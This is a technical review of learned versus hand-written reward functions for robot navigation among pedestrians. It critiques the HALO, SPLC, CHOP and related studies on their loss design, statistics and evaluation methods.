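Most of the images come from the public *Socially CompliAnt Navigation Dataset (SCAND)*. Karnan, Nair and colleagues (2022) recorded its 138 drives, 8.7 hours in all, on the campus of the University of Texas at Austin. Four people took turns steering a wheeled Jackal robot and a four-legged Spot with a joystick while walking about two metres behind.

HALO uses about 107,000 camera frames from 25 of these drives and about 33,000 from 116 new scenes. Three quarters of the training images therefore come from just 25 drives, which limits their variety. SCAND's front camera took 20 pictures a second, and at that rate 107,000 frames cover 89 minutes, close to the 95 minutes that 25 average SCAND drives would last. The robots averaged about 1.3 m/s, so they moved only about 6 cm between frames.

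People answered five yes-or-no questions about each frame, giving 700,000 answers in total. At one second each, that would take nearly 200 hours, although an annotator could probably reuse an answer for neighbouring frames.

The answers aren't rankings yet. To get a ranking, the program starts from the driver's own speed and turning rate in that frame, the *reference action*, and samples a grid of five speeds and five turning rates around it. It scores these 25 actions with a *Boltzmann distribution*, which makes the score fall exponentially as an action gets farther from the reference. In its simplest form,

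score = e^(−distance/T)

where T sets how quickly the score falls. With T = 1, the reference action has a score of 1, an action one unit away has 0.37, and an action two units away has 0.14. The program then multiplies the scores by factors that depend on people's answers. If someone says the robot shouldn't turn left, for instance, a factor below 1 could move the leftward actions down the ranking.

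HALO uses a formula, rather than a person, to rank the 25 actions from one driver's joystick command and five answers. The researchers wrote the formula by hand, so they had to decide how to weigh a difference in speed against a difference in turning rate, how fast the scores should fall, and how much each answer should count.

The formula also assumes that the driver chose well. In one recorded image, the driver turned right, over a kerb and through a dense group of pedestrians. The researchers suggest that a legged robot may have made this route feasible. Their trained policies went left instead. For an image like this, the formula gives higher scores to the route through the crowd unless the answers outweigh the driver's choice.

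The factor for danger is negative, which seems to conflict with HALO's rule that the reference action ranks first. Multiplying positive scores by a negative number reverses their order. For example, scores of 1, 0.37 and 0.14 become −1, −0.37 and −0.14, so the reference action drops from first place to last. The rule can hold only if the program exempts the reference action from the multiplication or returns it to first place afterwards. Even then, the other actions stay in reverse order.

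Suppose a driver turns hard to avoid a child. A gentler turn is one unit away from the driver's action, and going straight is two units away. If the scores of all actions except the driver's are multiplied by −1, the hard turn scores 1, the gentler turn −0.37 and going straight −0.14. A reward fitted to these scores would be higher for driving straight at the child than for turning a little too gently.

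A negative factor makes more sense as a way to mark the whole image as a bad situation. Subtracting a constant would do that without changing the ranking. Subtracting 2 from each original score gives −1, −1.63 and −1.86, which are all lower and still in the right order.

### From rankings to a reward

The reward is a neural network that takes an image and an action and returns one number. An existing image network, DINOv2, first divides the image into 256 patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers. HALO's training leaves DINOv2 unchanged, so the system does not have to learn visual features from a fairly small set of drives.

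The program calculates the path that the action would produce and draws it onto the image as a mask of 32 by 32 squares. A small network turns the mask into a 16 by 16 grid of weights, one for each patch. The program uses these weights to combine the patch descriptions, so the ground along the path can count for more than the rest of the scene. A path over crosswalk stripes and a path into the bushes in the same image then produce different descriptions. A final network turns the combined description into the reward.

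Training adjusts the network until its 25 rewards make the ranking probable under the Plackett-Luce model. Every predicted ranking would stay the same if the network added 5 to all 25 rewards for a picture of a crowded crossing and nothing to those for an empty path.

This doesn't affect a local planner, because all its candidates share the current image, but it matters a great deal in reinforcement learning, where the robot's actions determine which images come next. If the robot earned an extra 5 points per step at the crossing, the best policy might be to drive there and stay.

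The rankings leave this *level* of the reward open, so other parts of the training have to settle it. HALO's full loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

loss = Plackett-Luce loss + 2 · diversity + 0.01 · size + 0.05 · score error

The size term is the sum of the squared rewards. For given differences between the 25 rewards, it is smallest when they average zero, so on its own it would give a dangerous image and a safe one the same average reward. The score-error term pulls each reward towards the score from the Boltzmann formula, so images with lower scores get lower average rewards. How the rewards in one situation compare with those in another therefore depends largely on the researchers' formula and its factors, since people judged each image separately and never said which of two situations they preferred for the robot.

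The diversity term concerns the differences between rewards. Let D be the distance between two actions and Δ the difference between their rewards. The term is zero when

c · D ≤ Δ ≤ D/c

and grows outside that range, where c is a constant below 1. Nothing in this condition depends on the image. Veering left and veering right are far apart as actions, so the term pushes their rewards apart even if both are equally good ways around an obstacle.

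The upper limit could also keep the delivery robot from veering left instead of brushing past the pedestrian. To change that choice, the learned reward has to favour veering by more than 0.41 after weighting, or 2.05 before it. The two actions differ by 0.4 rad/s. If the program measures actions in metres and radians per second and c is 0.5, the diversity term penalises any reward difference above 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Training can still produce a larger reward difference if the rankings support it strongly enough, but the diversity term has twice the weight of the Plackett-Luce loss.

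### The terms that stay hand-written

The learned reward contains no information about where the robot is supposed to go. To send the robot to a goal, the researchers add terms of their own:

R = −(1/5 · goal distance + 1 · heading error) + 1/5 · learned reward

Goal distance and the learned reward have the same weight, so one point of learned reward counts as much as one metre of progress towards the goal. The researchers chose the learned reward's weight themselves, without using human judgements of robot behaviour, and kept the other weights from their hand-written reward.

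The hand-written reward in the comparison is the four-term formula used to score the delivery robot's three candidates, with an obstacle weight of 1/8. Its obstacle cost is calculated from LiDAR data and rises steeply as a path gets closer to an obstacle.

The researchers describe the learned reward as a replacement for the obstacle cost, but their combined formula also lacks the term for change of command. If they trained the policies that way, the rewards they compared differed in two ways. The missing term may matter because it rewards a robot for keeping its current command. At the crosswalk, one policy trained on the hand-written reward got stuck in a slight left turn and drove into the bushes. Something else may have caused this, but a test that included the term in both rewards would rule it out as the reason the policies behaved differently.

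### Ten runs in each of three places

The researchers tested HALO on a wheeled Clearpath Husky robot with a RealSense camera. They drove it along an outdoor route with pedestrians and a crosswalk, past pedestrians on pavement in low light, and down a hallway with glass walls. They used the learned reward both to train policies from the recordings, with IQL or TD3-BC, and to replace the LiDAR obstacle cost in the local planner DWA.

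The HALO test also included ordinary DWA and an outside camera-based method from *VANP* (2024). That method trains an image network on past images, a goal image and the driver's later actions, so that the network picks out the parts of a scene that matter for driving instead of the most eye-catching objects.

Each method made ten runs in each place. A run succeeded if the robot reached the goal without a collision. The table gives the preprint's success rates, with exact (Clopper-Pearson) 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The intervals show roughly which underlying success rates are compatible with the results of ten runs.

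| Method | Crosswalk | Low light | Glass hallway | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward, IQL | 80% (44–97) | 90% (55–100) | 80% (44–97) | 25 of 30 |
| Hand-written reward, IQL | 50% (19–81) | 10% (0–45) | 0% (0–31) | 6 of 30 |
| Learned reward, TD3-BC | 10% (0–45) | 70% (35–93) | 10% (0–45) | 9 of 30 |
| Hand-written reward, TD3-BC | 0% (0–31) | 0% (0–31) | 0% (0–31) | 0 of 30 |
| Learned reward inside DWA | 70% (35–93) | 70% (35–93) | 40% (12–74) | 18 of 30 |
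| DWA with LiDAR | 80% (44–97) | 100% (69–100) | 0% (0–31) | 18 of 30 |
| *VANP* | 60% (26–88) | 60% (26–88) | no result | 12 of 20 |

With IQL, the learned reward clearly did better than the hand-written one in low light and in the hallway. By Fisher's exact test, if the two rewards were equally good, gaps as large as nine successes to one or eight to none would appear only about one time in a thousand. A gap as large as the eight to five at the crosswalk would appear about 35% of the time, so it could easily be luck.

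The intervals cover only chance variation across ten runs with one trained network, not variation from training. The researchers report that versions saved at different points in training had different strengths. One might be great outdoors and another better at avoiding people indoors, and they couldn't tell which was which until they tested them. Training the system again might therefore change the results noticeably. If the researchers chose a version after seeing it drive, its success rate would probably be higher than that of a version chosen in advance.

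The hand-written reward may also have been a weak baseline. DWA also scores its paths with hand-written terms, and it completed 18 of 20 runs at the crosswalk and in low light, while the hand-written reward with IQL completed six. Hand-written terms can evidently work in these places, so the failure may come from combining this particular formula with these recordings and IQL, a mismatch like those in Booth and colleagues' food-and-water experiment.

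HALO's advantage in the hallway may come more from its camera than from the human judgements. If the LiDAR sensor missed glass in the recordings, a reward computed from its data would have given no penalty for driving at the glass. HALO's images at least contain reflections and door frames from which a network can learn.

The two versions of DWA make a cleaner comparison because only the obstacle term differs. Both completed 18 of 30 runs. With the learned term, DWA completed four more runs in the glass hallway, one fewer at the crosswalk and three fewer in low light, but each of these differences could be chance. The result is still useful for anyone who wants a robot without LiDAR, because a learned reward and a cheap camera matched the classical planner overall. But the total depends on which places the researchers chose. The learned term would probably have completed more runs than the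 classical version if a second glass hallway had replaced the crosswalk, and fewer if a second dark pavement had.

Replacing the learning algorithm made about as much difference as replacing the reward. The learned reward led to 25 successes with IQL and nine with TD3-BC.

### What did IQL learn from the reward?

The IQL policy produced the best result in the test, but it's hard to say how much of its success came from the human judgements. IQL evaluates only recorded actions, and the recorded action in each image is the reference action, which HALO is supposed to rank first. IQL therefore uses only the reference action's reward, not the rewards for the alternatives. The rankings contain no information about how this reward compares between images, so that information has to come from the extra terms in the loss.

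If the top-ranked action gets a reward of about 2 in every image, the learned reward adds the same 0.4 to every step after weighting, and only the terms for goal distance and heading distinguish one step from another. The policy would then mostly imitate the drivers, preferring actions that lead towards the goal. Careful drivers stay away from glass walls and pedestrians, so imitation could be enough to complete many of the runs. By contrast, the obstacle and smoothness terms in the hand-written reward would have pulled the policy away from the drivers' behaviour.

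The score-error term could instead give dangerous images a lower level. The policy would then learn from people's judgements to avoid situations they had marked as dangerous.

The researchers could decide between these explanations by training the same policy with the learned reward set to zero and checking whether it still reaches the goal in eight or nine runs out of ten. The outcome isn't obvious, because constant rewards were often good enough in Shin and colleagues' tests. The comparisons in HALO include neither such a policy nor one that purely imitates. The researchers call their TD3-BC policies "behavior cloning", the usual name for pure imitation, but TD3-BC also uses a reward. The same group later dropped the reward model. In *CHOP*, Seneviratne, An and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned policies directly on the paths that people preferred.

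The learned reward has a larger role inside DWA, where the planner uses it to score every candidate action, including actions that no driver took. The differences between these scores for the same image decide what the robot does. This is also a harder use of the reward, because training covered only 25 actions around each driver's choice, and some of the planner's candidates may lie well outside that grid. That could help explain why the learned reward led to fewer successes inside DWA than with IQL.

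### Three gains from one crosswalk

On the project's web page, Seneviratne and colleagues report that HALO improved on state-of-the-art camera-based methods by at least 33.3% in success rate, 12.9% in path length and 26.6% in *Fréchet distance*, which measures how far the robot's path departs from a human driver's. It is the length of the shortest leash that could connect a person walking along one path to a dog walking along the other, if neither turned back.

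All three gains match comparisons with a single method, *VANP*, in a single place, the crosswalk:

| Measure at the crosswalk | *VANP* | HALO with IQL | HALO inside DWA | Source of the reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 60% | **80%** | 70% | IQL: 20/60 = 33.3% |
| Path length, as a multiple of the human's | 1.205 | **1.049** | 1.212 | IQL: 0.156/1.205 = 12.9% |
| Fréchet distance (m) | 1.216 | 1.140 | **0.892** | DWA: 0.324/1.216 = 26.6% |

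No single version of HALO achieved all three improvements. With IQL, the Fréchet distance was only about 6% lower than VANP's. Inside DWA, the learned reward gave slightly longer paths than VANP and a 16.7% relative gain in success. The 33.3% gain in success comes from eight successes instead of six, and two equally good methods would show a gap that large about 63% of the time.

The IQL policy did better in low light, where it improved on *VANP* by 50% in success rate, 20% in path length and 55% in Fréchet distance. The "at least" claim therefore holds for its success rate and path length in the two places where both methods ran. It holds for Fréchet distance only if the crosswalk figure comes from a different version of HALO.

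Path length is a poor measure here because the averages include failed runs. In low light, the policy trained with TD3-BC on the hand-written reward had the shortest average path, 0.213 times the human's, but it never reached the goal. SPL, the score that Kadian and colleagues used, avoids this problem by counting every failed run as zero.

The Fréchet distance has a different weakness, because a path can be considerate to pedestrians without resembling the human's. In low light, DWA with the learned reward kept well away from pedestrians, while ordinary DWA drove directly towards the goal. The researchers consider the first behaviour more socially aware. Yet with the learned reward, the average Fréchet distance from the human's path was 1.57 m, compared with 0.68 m for ordinary DWA. Failed runs may account for part of the gap. The human driver may also have passed fairly close to people,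 in which case keeping well away from them would have increased the Fréchet distance.

None of the three measures records how close the robot came to a pedestrian. A robot that passed very close to the woman looking at her phone but didn't touch her would count as a success. HALO's researchers wanted to capture preferences beyond avoiding collisions, but the evidence that the robot behaved more considerately consists of their descriptions of the runs.

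In the conference proceedings abstract, Seneviratne and colleagues leave out all three percentages and say only that HALO improves on state-of-the-art methods in success rate and path length, with a lower Fréchet distance, although ordinary DWA equalled or exceeded the IQL policy's success rate in two of the three places.

### One new robot

The project page also claims that HALO's policies generalise to environments and hardware that were not in the training data. The abstract in the proceedings mentions multiple scenarios but makes no claim about unseen hardware.

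The claim rests on one robot, the Husky. It was new to the system, and so was its camera, since both SCAND robots carried an Azure Kinect. But SCAND's Jackal is also a wheeled robot from Clearpath, so the change of robot was modest. A robot with car-like steering or a camera mounted at a very different height would have been a harder test.

The test places were also new, but what they contained was often familiar. Karnan and colleagues tagged 34 of their drives with street crossings and 57 with sidewalks. HALO's eight successes in the glass hallway are better evidence of generalisation, particularly because the LiDAR planner had none there. Three places are still very few for estimating how well the robot would do elsewhere.

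The researchers report that the robot lacked awareness of its own width. They attribute this to training on robots of different sizes, widths and turning radii. The reward network has no input for the robot's body, so it gives a path in a given image the same score whichever robot is driving. Suppose two posts are 75 cm apart. A robot 45 cm wide has 15 cm to spare on each side, while one 70 cm wide has 2.5 cm. If drivers took the narrow robot through gaps like this, the reward will encourage the wide one to do the same. In Nav2's cost map, an engineer can correct for a wider robot by changing one number, the radius r.

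Stairs raise the same difficulty. Twenty-two SCAND drives include stairs, which Spot can climb but a wheeled robot can't. If any of those drives were among the 25 used to train HALO, the training data contains images in which driving onto a staircase is the top-ranked action.

The robot also tended to stop avoiding obstacles once it could no longer see them, sometimes steering around one and then turning back into it. This can happen because the policy uses only the current image. For example, if the camera covers 70° and an obstacle stands half a metre to the right of the robot's line of travel, the obstacle leaves the picture when it is still 0.5/tan 35° = 0.71 m ahead. From then on, the image is the same whether or not the obstacle is there. The learned reward also depends only on that image, so it can't score a right turn lower when the obstacle is present. Relabelling the data wouldn't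 help, because the network would need a memory, a wider camera or a map.

Light also caused problems. The robot sometimes failed to avoid obstacles in places where it had succeeded before, although it could drive at night and among reflections and glare. The researchers found the system's performance very inconsistent in general, and they often couldn't tell why it failed to avoid an obstacle.

An engineer can check a hand-written reward by recomputing it with the true positions of the robot and the obstacles. HALO computes its reward directly from pixels, so there is no separate distance measurement to correct. If it gives a high score to a path that ends in a glass wall, the engineer can't tell from the score alone whether the network missed the glass or detected it but failed to treat it as dangerous.

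## Do learned rewards beat hand-written ones elsewhere?

The two rewards in HALO's test relied on different sensors, and each policy had only ten runs per place. A simulator avoids both problems. *SPLC* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used one to compare four rewards for a robot crossing a crowd. Whether the learned reward beat the hand-written one depended on the training algorithm.

### Three algorithms, three answers

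In the simulation, six pedestrians walk around a circle 4 m in radius and use ORCA, a standard formula for simulated crowds, to avoid collisions. The training data was half a million steps of mediocre driving, in which the robot reached its goal on 76.2% of trips and hit someone on 23.6%. The team trained policies on this data with three offline algorithms: IQL, TD3-BC and conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers its estimates for actions missing from the recordings. They changed only the reward and tested each policy in 500 cases.

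| Reward | Success with IQL | Success with CQL | Success with TD3-BC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 93.4% | 36.4% | 82.4% |
| Learned from people's labels | 93.2% | 82.6% | 62.2% |
| Learned, with allowance for faulty labels | 92.2% | 86.2% | 79.0% |
| SPLC's own | 94.6% | 95.4% | 90.6% |

Training on the reward learned from people's labels led to one fewer success than training on the hand-written reward with IQL, 231 more with CQL and 101 fewer with TD3-BC. The last two gaps are far too large to come from the choice of test trips. Luck in training could still explain part of them, because the team reports no repeat training runs.

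With IQL, the results for the four rewards were within 2.4 percentage points of one another, and all of them beat the recorded driving by at least 16 points. These results may have depended little on the reward. A policy trained with every reward set to zero, as in Shin and colleagues' tests, would show how much the reward mattered, but the comparison doesn't include one. In HALO's test, however, IQL produced a large gap between the rewards.

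The robot also failed in different ways under the two rewards. With TD3-BC, the reward learned from people's labels led to collisions on 7.0% of trips, compared with 13.0% for the hand-written reward. The learned reward had a lower success rate because the robot ran out of time on 30.8% of trips. For a delivery robot among pedestrians, running out of time may be better than colliding. Chen and colleagues claim that SPLC's reward was best on every measure with TD3-BC, but its collision rate was 7.4%, slightly higher than the 7.0% above.

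### Hand-engineering the labels

The labels for SPLC's own reward come from a program instead of people. The program compares 2,000 pairs of 15-step clips. If the robot hits someone in only one clip, the other clip wins. Otherwise, the clip with more progress towards the goal wins. The time spent too close to pedestrians only adjusts the label's confidence value.

Each label is a probability, and a network learns to match it under the Bradley-Terry model. A probability P corresponds to a difference of ln(P/(1 − P)) between the clips' total rewards:

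| Clip A compared with clip B | Label for A | Matching reward difference |
|---|---|---|
| No collision, while B has one | 90% | 2.20 |
| 1 m more progress, equal time near people | 70% | 0.85 |
| 1 cm more progress, equal time near people | 70% | 0.85 |
| 1 cm more progress, but near people throughout, while B never is | 62% | 0.51 |

The trained network will smooth these targets, because no reward can make a centimetre and a metre equally valuable in every pair. But the rule never ranks the clip with less progress higher just because the robot stays farther from people.

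The 90% is effectively a collision penalty. If the researchers had chosen 99%, the matching difference in reward would be 4.6, and 99.9% would give 6.9. They also had to choose the order of the criteria, the 70%, the size of the adjustment and the danger zone around each pedestrian, so they hand-engineered the labels instead of the reward.

This can still make the engineer's job easier, because choosing the better of two clips is often simpler than scoring every step, and the network estimates how much each step contributed. But if the rule leaves out a preference, such as not driving between two people who are talking, the network can learn it only where it coincides with collisions, progress or closeness.

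Chen and colleagues attribute the weaker results from human labels to the labellers' subjectivity, but they don't say who the labellers were. The choice of test may also explain the results, because it counts collisions and arrivals, which are close to the top two criteria in SPLC's rule. If the labellers also cared about comfort, a reward that reflected their preferences could lower the robot's success rate, and the test wouldn't measure any improvement in comfort.

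On a real TurtleBot4, the SPLC policy trained with IQL got past five pedestrians and reached its goal. The team does not describe running the same test with the hand-written reward.

### Crusher's well-tuned baseline

Simulated comparisons often take their hand-written reward from an earlier paper. The hand-written cost function for the off-road vehicle Crusher was tuned much more thoroughly. Its developers worked on the function for the vehicle's onboard sensors for more than three years. They logged 145 changes to its structure and over 300 to its parameters, which Silver and colleagues estimate took hundreds of hours. Driving the 3 km of demonstrations for the learned version took only a few hours, not counting the time spent developing the learning method.

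The team then tested the hand-tuned cost function and three learned ones on the same 295 stretches between waypoints, driving more than 150 km in total. The safety-stop counts below are calculated from the published rates.

| Cost function | Average speed (m/s) | Changes of direction per metre | Safety stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned | 3.24 | 0.107 | 8 |
| Learned with the long-range planner | 3.34 | 0.081 | 16 |
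| Learned with the local planner | 3.28 | 0.100 | 10 |
| Learned with the local planner, after adjusting the demonstrations to moves it could make | 3.39 | 0.082 | 9 |

With the best learned function, Crusher drove faster, turned and reversed less, and had about as many safety stops. The gains in speed and driving are small but statistically significant. The safety result is less certain, because eight or nine stops are too few to rule out a moderate increase in risk.

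Like the SPLC results, the doubled number of stops in the second row shows that a cost function can fit the demonstrations and still be wrong for the planner that will use it. Crusher's local planner considers only a few moves at a time, so it needs high obstacle costs before it will swerve. The costs that reproduced people's routes with the more flexible long-range planner were too low for the local planner.

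Learning helped more with the maps that Crusher made from satellite images. On a 2 km² site, the team measured how far planned routes departed from an expert's, on a scale from 0 to 1. The hand-made map, built by first sorting the ground into classes, scored 0.56. Learning the costs of the same classes lowered this to 0.52, and learning from the full image features instead lowered it to 0.43. About two thirds of the improvement therefore came from information lost in sorting the ground into classes.

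The learned maps also did better in the field. Crusher drove two courses once with each kind of map, while its onboard system scored the terrain it crossed using sensor data and a hand-tuned cost function, not the learned one. With the learned map, it travelled 2–3% farther, but the total terrain cost was 23% lower on one course and 15% lower on the other.

### Improving the formula

A learned reward that beats one formula may lose to a better one. Soualhi, Saraydaryan and Matignon (2026), in *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling*, built theirs on *proxemics*, the anthropologist Edward Hall's theory of the distances people keep from one another. The formula surrounds each person with a cost that is highest up close and fades through Hall's intimate, personal, social and public zones. It averages this cost over the area within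 5 m of the robot, giving more weight to places near the robot. If C is the average, then

social reward = −15 · (C now − C one step earlier)

The robot also gets 10 points for arriving, −10 for a collision and one point per metre of progress. The team trained two navigation methods, AttnGraph and MultiSoc, in a simulated crowd of 15 people. They compared the new term with no social term and with two earlier hand-written ones, based on distance and on relative velocity. Each success rate is an average over three training runs:

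| Method and scene | No social term | Distance | Velocity | Proxemics | Closest approach: none → proxemics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnGraph, crossing a circle | 83% | 81% | 86% | 87% | 0.48 → 0.65 m |
| MultiSoc, crossing a circle | 88% | 81% | 85% | 89% | 0.48 → 0.58 m |
| AttnGraph, corridor | 72% | 67% | 59% | 74% | 0.16 → 0.67 m |
| MultiSoc, corridor | 60% | 66% | 77% | 80% | 0.19 → 0.71 m |

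The proxemic term had the highest success rate in every row, but it led the runner-up by only one to three percentage points, mostly within the variation between training runs. The change in distance was much clearer, especially in the corridor. The velocity term's effect again depended heavily on the training method. In the corridor, it lowered AttnGraph's success rate by 13 points and raised MultiSoc's by 17.

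The proxemic term makes the robot keep its distance, but it isn't obvious why, because the term is close in form to Ng, Harada and Russell's potential-based bonus, which can't change the best policy. Suppose C rises from 0.2 to 0.5 as the robot approaches someone and falls back ten steps later. The robot loses 4.5 points and then regains them, but discounting at 0.99 per step reduces the regained points to 4.07. The close pass therefore lowers its total discounted reward by only 0.43 points. If the robot collides instead, it never regains the points, so the term also adds to the collision penalty.

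Soualhi and colleagues rewarded the change in C, instead of penalising C itself, to give the algorithm a steadier signal. The robot may therefore keep its distance largely because of how the training proceeds. If so, longer training or a better algorithm could reduce the distance.

The proxemic term also does not fix the old problem with collision weights. Because the reward for arriving and the penalty for a collision are both 10, setting off scores higher than staying put whenever the chance of arriving is above 50%, even without counting the reward for progress. With the new term, the robots still hit someone in 10–23% of episodes.

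A different hand-written term keeps a robot off lawns and roads. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SocialNav*, trained a large camera-based model to imitate recorded routes and then improved it by reinforcement learning. Their reward has terms for resembling an expert's route, moving smoothly and making progress, plus a social term for keeping clear of places where pedestrians shouldn't walk. They removed the social term to measure its effect in simulated parks, streets, offices and a campus:

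| Training | Success | Distance travelled on permitted ground |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 84.4% | 78.2% |
| Reinforcement learning without the social term | 84.7% | 61.4% |
| Reinforcement learning with the social term | 86.1% | 82.5% |

Failed trips count as zero in the last column. Removing the term lowered this score by 21 percentage points, but that drop overstates the term's benefit. Without the term, reinforcement learning made the robot almost 17 points worse than imitation alone, because the remaining terms favoured short cuts. The complete reward improved on imitation by only 4.3 points.

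The formula also relied on the model's earlier training. That training data included 1.2 million images in which people had outlined where pedestrians may walk, written explanations of navigation decisions, and general questions about images. Without this part of the data, reinforcement learning with the same reward slightly lowered the share of permitted ground, from 69.8% to 68.1%. Human judgement can thus enter through perception, and the formula then has to specify only how the robot should use it. Guo and colleagues still list the hand-written rules as a limitation and suggest that vision-language models could provide richer rewards.

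Neither the proxemics study nor SocialNav includes a reward learned from people's preferences, but they do show that beating one hand-written formula is weak evidence about hand-written rewards in general.

### How often does a classical planner go wrong?

If ordinary planners already drive acceptably most of the time, an average test can show little benefit from a better reward. Raj, Hu and colleagues (2023) tested this premise with the SCAND recordings in *Rethinking Social Robot Navigation*. They gave four classical planners the robot's sensor readings and a goal 10 m ahead on the human driver's route. They then compared each planned route with the driver's by *Hausdorff distance*, the greatest distance from a point on either route to the nearest point on the other.

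The standard ROS planner, move_base, stayed within 1 m of the human route in over 80% of the scenarios, with its default settings and no terms for social behaviour. The other three planners had such terms but matched the drivers less often. In about 5% of scenarios, the planners departed from the human route by more than 3 m. Raj and colleagues examined 50 of these and found that many required reasoning the planners lacked, such as expecting people in a queue to make room.

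The 80% figure is a generous estimate of good behaviour. Two routes a metre apart could both count as a match, even if one brushes past the woman with the phone and the other gives her plenty of space. The measure also ignores speed, and the driver's route isn't always the only acceptable one, as the researchers acknowledge.

A 1 km delivery contains 100 stretches of 10 m, so at SCAND's 5% rate the robot would plan a badly different route about five times per trip. The number could be lower on quiet streets, and several bad plans could belong to the same encounter.

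Raj and colleagues also asked people to rate real robots from 1 to 5 after meeting them head-on, at an intersection or in a doorway. They compared move_base with a policy that imitated the SCAND drivers and with a hybrid that switched to the imitating policy when a classifier expected move_base to do badly. Ten people rated each situation with each robot:

| Robot and situation | move_base | Imitation | Hybrid |
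|---|---|---|---|
| Jackal, head-on | 2.66 | 3.63 | **4.04** |
| Jackal, intersection | 3.98 | 2.49 | **4.06** |
| Jackal, doorway | **4.08** | 2.84 | 3.89 |
| Spot, head-on | **3.73** | 3.41 | 3.70 |
| Spot, intersection | 2.72 | 3.13 | **3.48** |
| Spot, doorway | 3.29 | 3.54 | **3.82** |

The classical planner and the imitating policy each beat the other in three situations. The imitating policy learned actions, not a reward, so these scores can't show whether learned rewards beat hand-written ones. They do suggest keeping a classical planner for ordinary driving and focusing learning and testing on situations where it fails.

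### What a fair comparison needs

Both rewards should get the same amount of human work. For the learned reward, this includes collecting labels, writing any labelling rules and choosing the network's settings. The engineer writing the other reward by hand should be free to try several formulas in the same setting, since changing one term raised MultiSoc's success rate in the corridor from 60% to 80%.

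The learned and hand-written rewards should also use the same sensors and the same information from them. If the learned reward uses camera images and the hand-written one uses LiDAR, researchers can add a version of each that uses the other's data. Silver and colleagues did something similar when they trained a cost function on the hand-made terrain classes. That let them separate the benefit of learning from the benefit of a richer description of the terrain.

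Engineers should test each reward with several learning algorithms and, where possible, a local planner. They shouldn't tune a reward on the same algorithms they use to evaluate it, and every offline comparison should include a policy trained with a constant reward.

Smaller differences take more runs to detect. The figures below give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level.

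| Difference to detect | Trips needed with each reward |
|---|---|
| Success rate of 50% or 80% | About 40 |
| Success rate of 80% or 90% | About 200 |
| Collision rate of 1% or 0.5% | About 4,700 |

Researchers also need to repeat the training with each reward, which the SPLC team didn't report doing.

Finally, the measure of success should be independent of both rewards. SPLC's labels and its test both favoured avoiding collisions and making progress, and the proxemic term rewarded distances similar to those its test counted. People who gave no training labels and don't know which reward controls the robot could judge the results instead. Raj and colleagues came close to this by shuffling the order of their three methods and asking people about each encounter as soon as it ended.

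## Do learned rewards carry over to new places and robots?

A delivery company can't collect human judgements at every address its robots visit, or start again whenever it buys a different model. It needs a reward that still works when the surroundings or the robot change. Researchers often call any success outside the training data "generalisation", but tests can depart from that data in very different ways:

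| Test | What changes | Example, for a reward learned on one campus |
|---|---|---|
| New frames | The moment of recording | The same robot on a familiar path, one second later |
| New sites | The place | The same robot in a shopping street |
| New robots | The body | A wider robot on the same campus |
| New sites and robots | Both | The wider robot in the shopping street |

HALO's trials on the Husky belong in the last row, although the places and the robot were much like those in the recordings. The order of the rows is only a rough guide to how much changed, since a hallway with glass walls can be a bigger change than a slightly different robot.

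### Preferred paths on familiar ground

Seneviratne and colleagues tested CHOP, the later system that drops HALO's reward model, at both ends of this scale. They took 187,920 images from SCAND and gave each one four candidate paths. One was the path the robot drove, and two were copies of it rotated left and right. For the fourth, an annotator clicked where the robot should head, and a program adapted the recorded path to end there. The annotator could also tell the robot to stop.

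Annotators then compared the paths two at a time. Each image had four paths, which make six pairs, so there were 1,127,520 comparisons in total. Eight people did about 141,000 each. At three seconds per comparison, the fastest rate among Christiano and colleagues' contractors, that would take each person almost 120 hours. Nobody compared paths for an image in which they had chosen the target.

The path that wins the most comparisons becomes the training target for its image. Seneviratne and colleagues used these targets to *fine-tune*, or continue training, three existing policies that turn a camera image and a goal into a short path. On SCAND images held back from training, they then counted near-collisions, which are predicted paths that come closer to an obstacle than the width of the robot.

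| Policy | Near-collisions before | Near-collisions after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniVLA | 2,453 | 897 | −63% |
| ViNT | 5,192 | 3,848 | −26% |
| GNM | 5,529 | 2,219 | −60% |

The distances come from LiDAR, while the annotators judged camera images, so the policies weren't simply reproducing the labels. But this only tests the policies on new frames. The number of images exactly matches six per second over SCAND's 8.7 hours, which would put successive images about 22 cm apart at the robots' average speed. Seneviratne and colleagues don't say how they split the images into training and test sets. If they picked a tenth at random for testing, 99% of the test images would have an immediate neighbour in the training set. Holding back whole drives would be a stricter test, but those drives would still come from the same campus.

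The number of near-collisions can also fall because the policy predicts shorter paths. A path that ends after 1 m usually stays farther from obstacles than one that continues for 3 m, and annotators often chose to stop. A recording can't show whether the robot would still have reached its goal.

### Nine results on another quadruped

To find out, the team drove a Vision60, a four-legged robot from Ghost Robotics, through three indoor scenes with people walking towards it. Both the site and the robot were new to the preference data, although SCAND's Spot also has four legs. The table gives success rates before and after fine-tuning:

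| Policy | Open room | Corridor with glass walls | Passage between desks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniVLA | 0% → 20% | 80% → 100% | 0% → 100% |
| ViNT | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 40% → 20% |
| GNM | 60% → 100% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 60% |

Seneviratne and colleagues report that CHOP improved average success by 24.4%. This is the mean change in percentage points over the nine cells:

(20 + 20 + 100 + 0 + 0 − 20 + 40 + 0 + 60)/9 = 220/9 = 24.4

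OmniVLA's result between the desks supplies 100 of the 220 points. Without it, the mean change would be 15 points.

All the rates are multiples of 20%, which suggests five runs per cell. If so, the total rose from nine successes in 45 runs to 20 in 45. Between the desks, OmniVLA went from no successes to five, a change that would happen by chance only about one time in 126. None of the other cells is convincing by itself. ViNT didn't benefit, and its average collisions rose slightly, from 0.93 to 1.0 per run. The researchers suggest that ViNT was too weak in these scenes for better targets to help.

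CHOP trains the policies directly, so these runs can't show whether a learned reward would transfer. The researchers leave reward models to future work. They also don't report a control policy fine-tuned on the operators' original paths. Such a policy would have had the same extra training on SCAND's images, which alone might have improved its driving.

The labels did seem to matter. In the corridor and between the desks, the fine-tuned policies sometimes stopped and waited for people to pass. The operators in SCAND rarely stopped, but the annotators often preferred it, so the policies probably learned this from the annotators.

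### Turning rejected paths into a reward map

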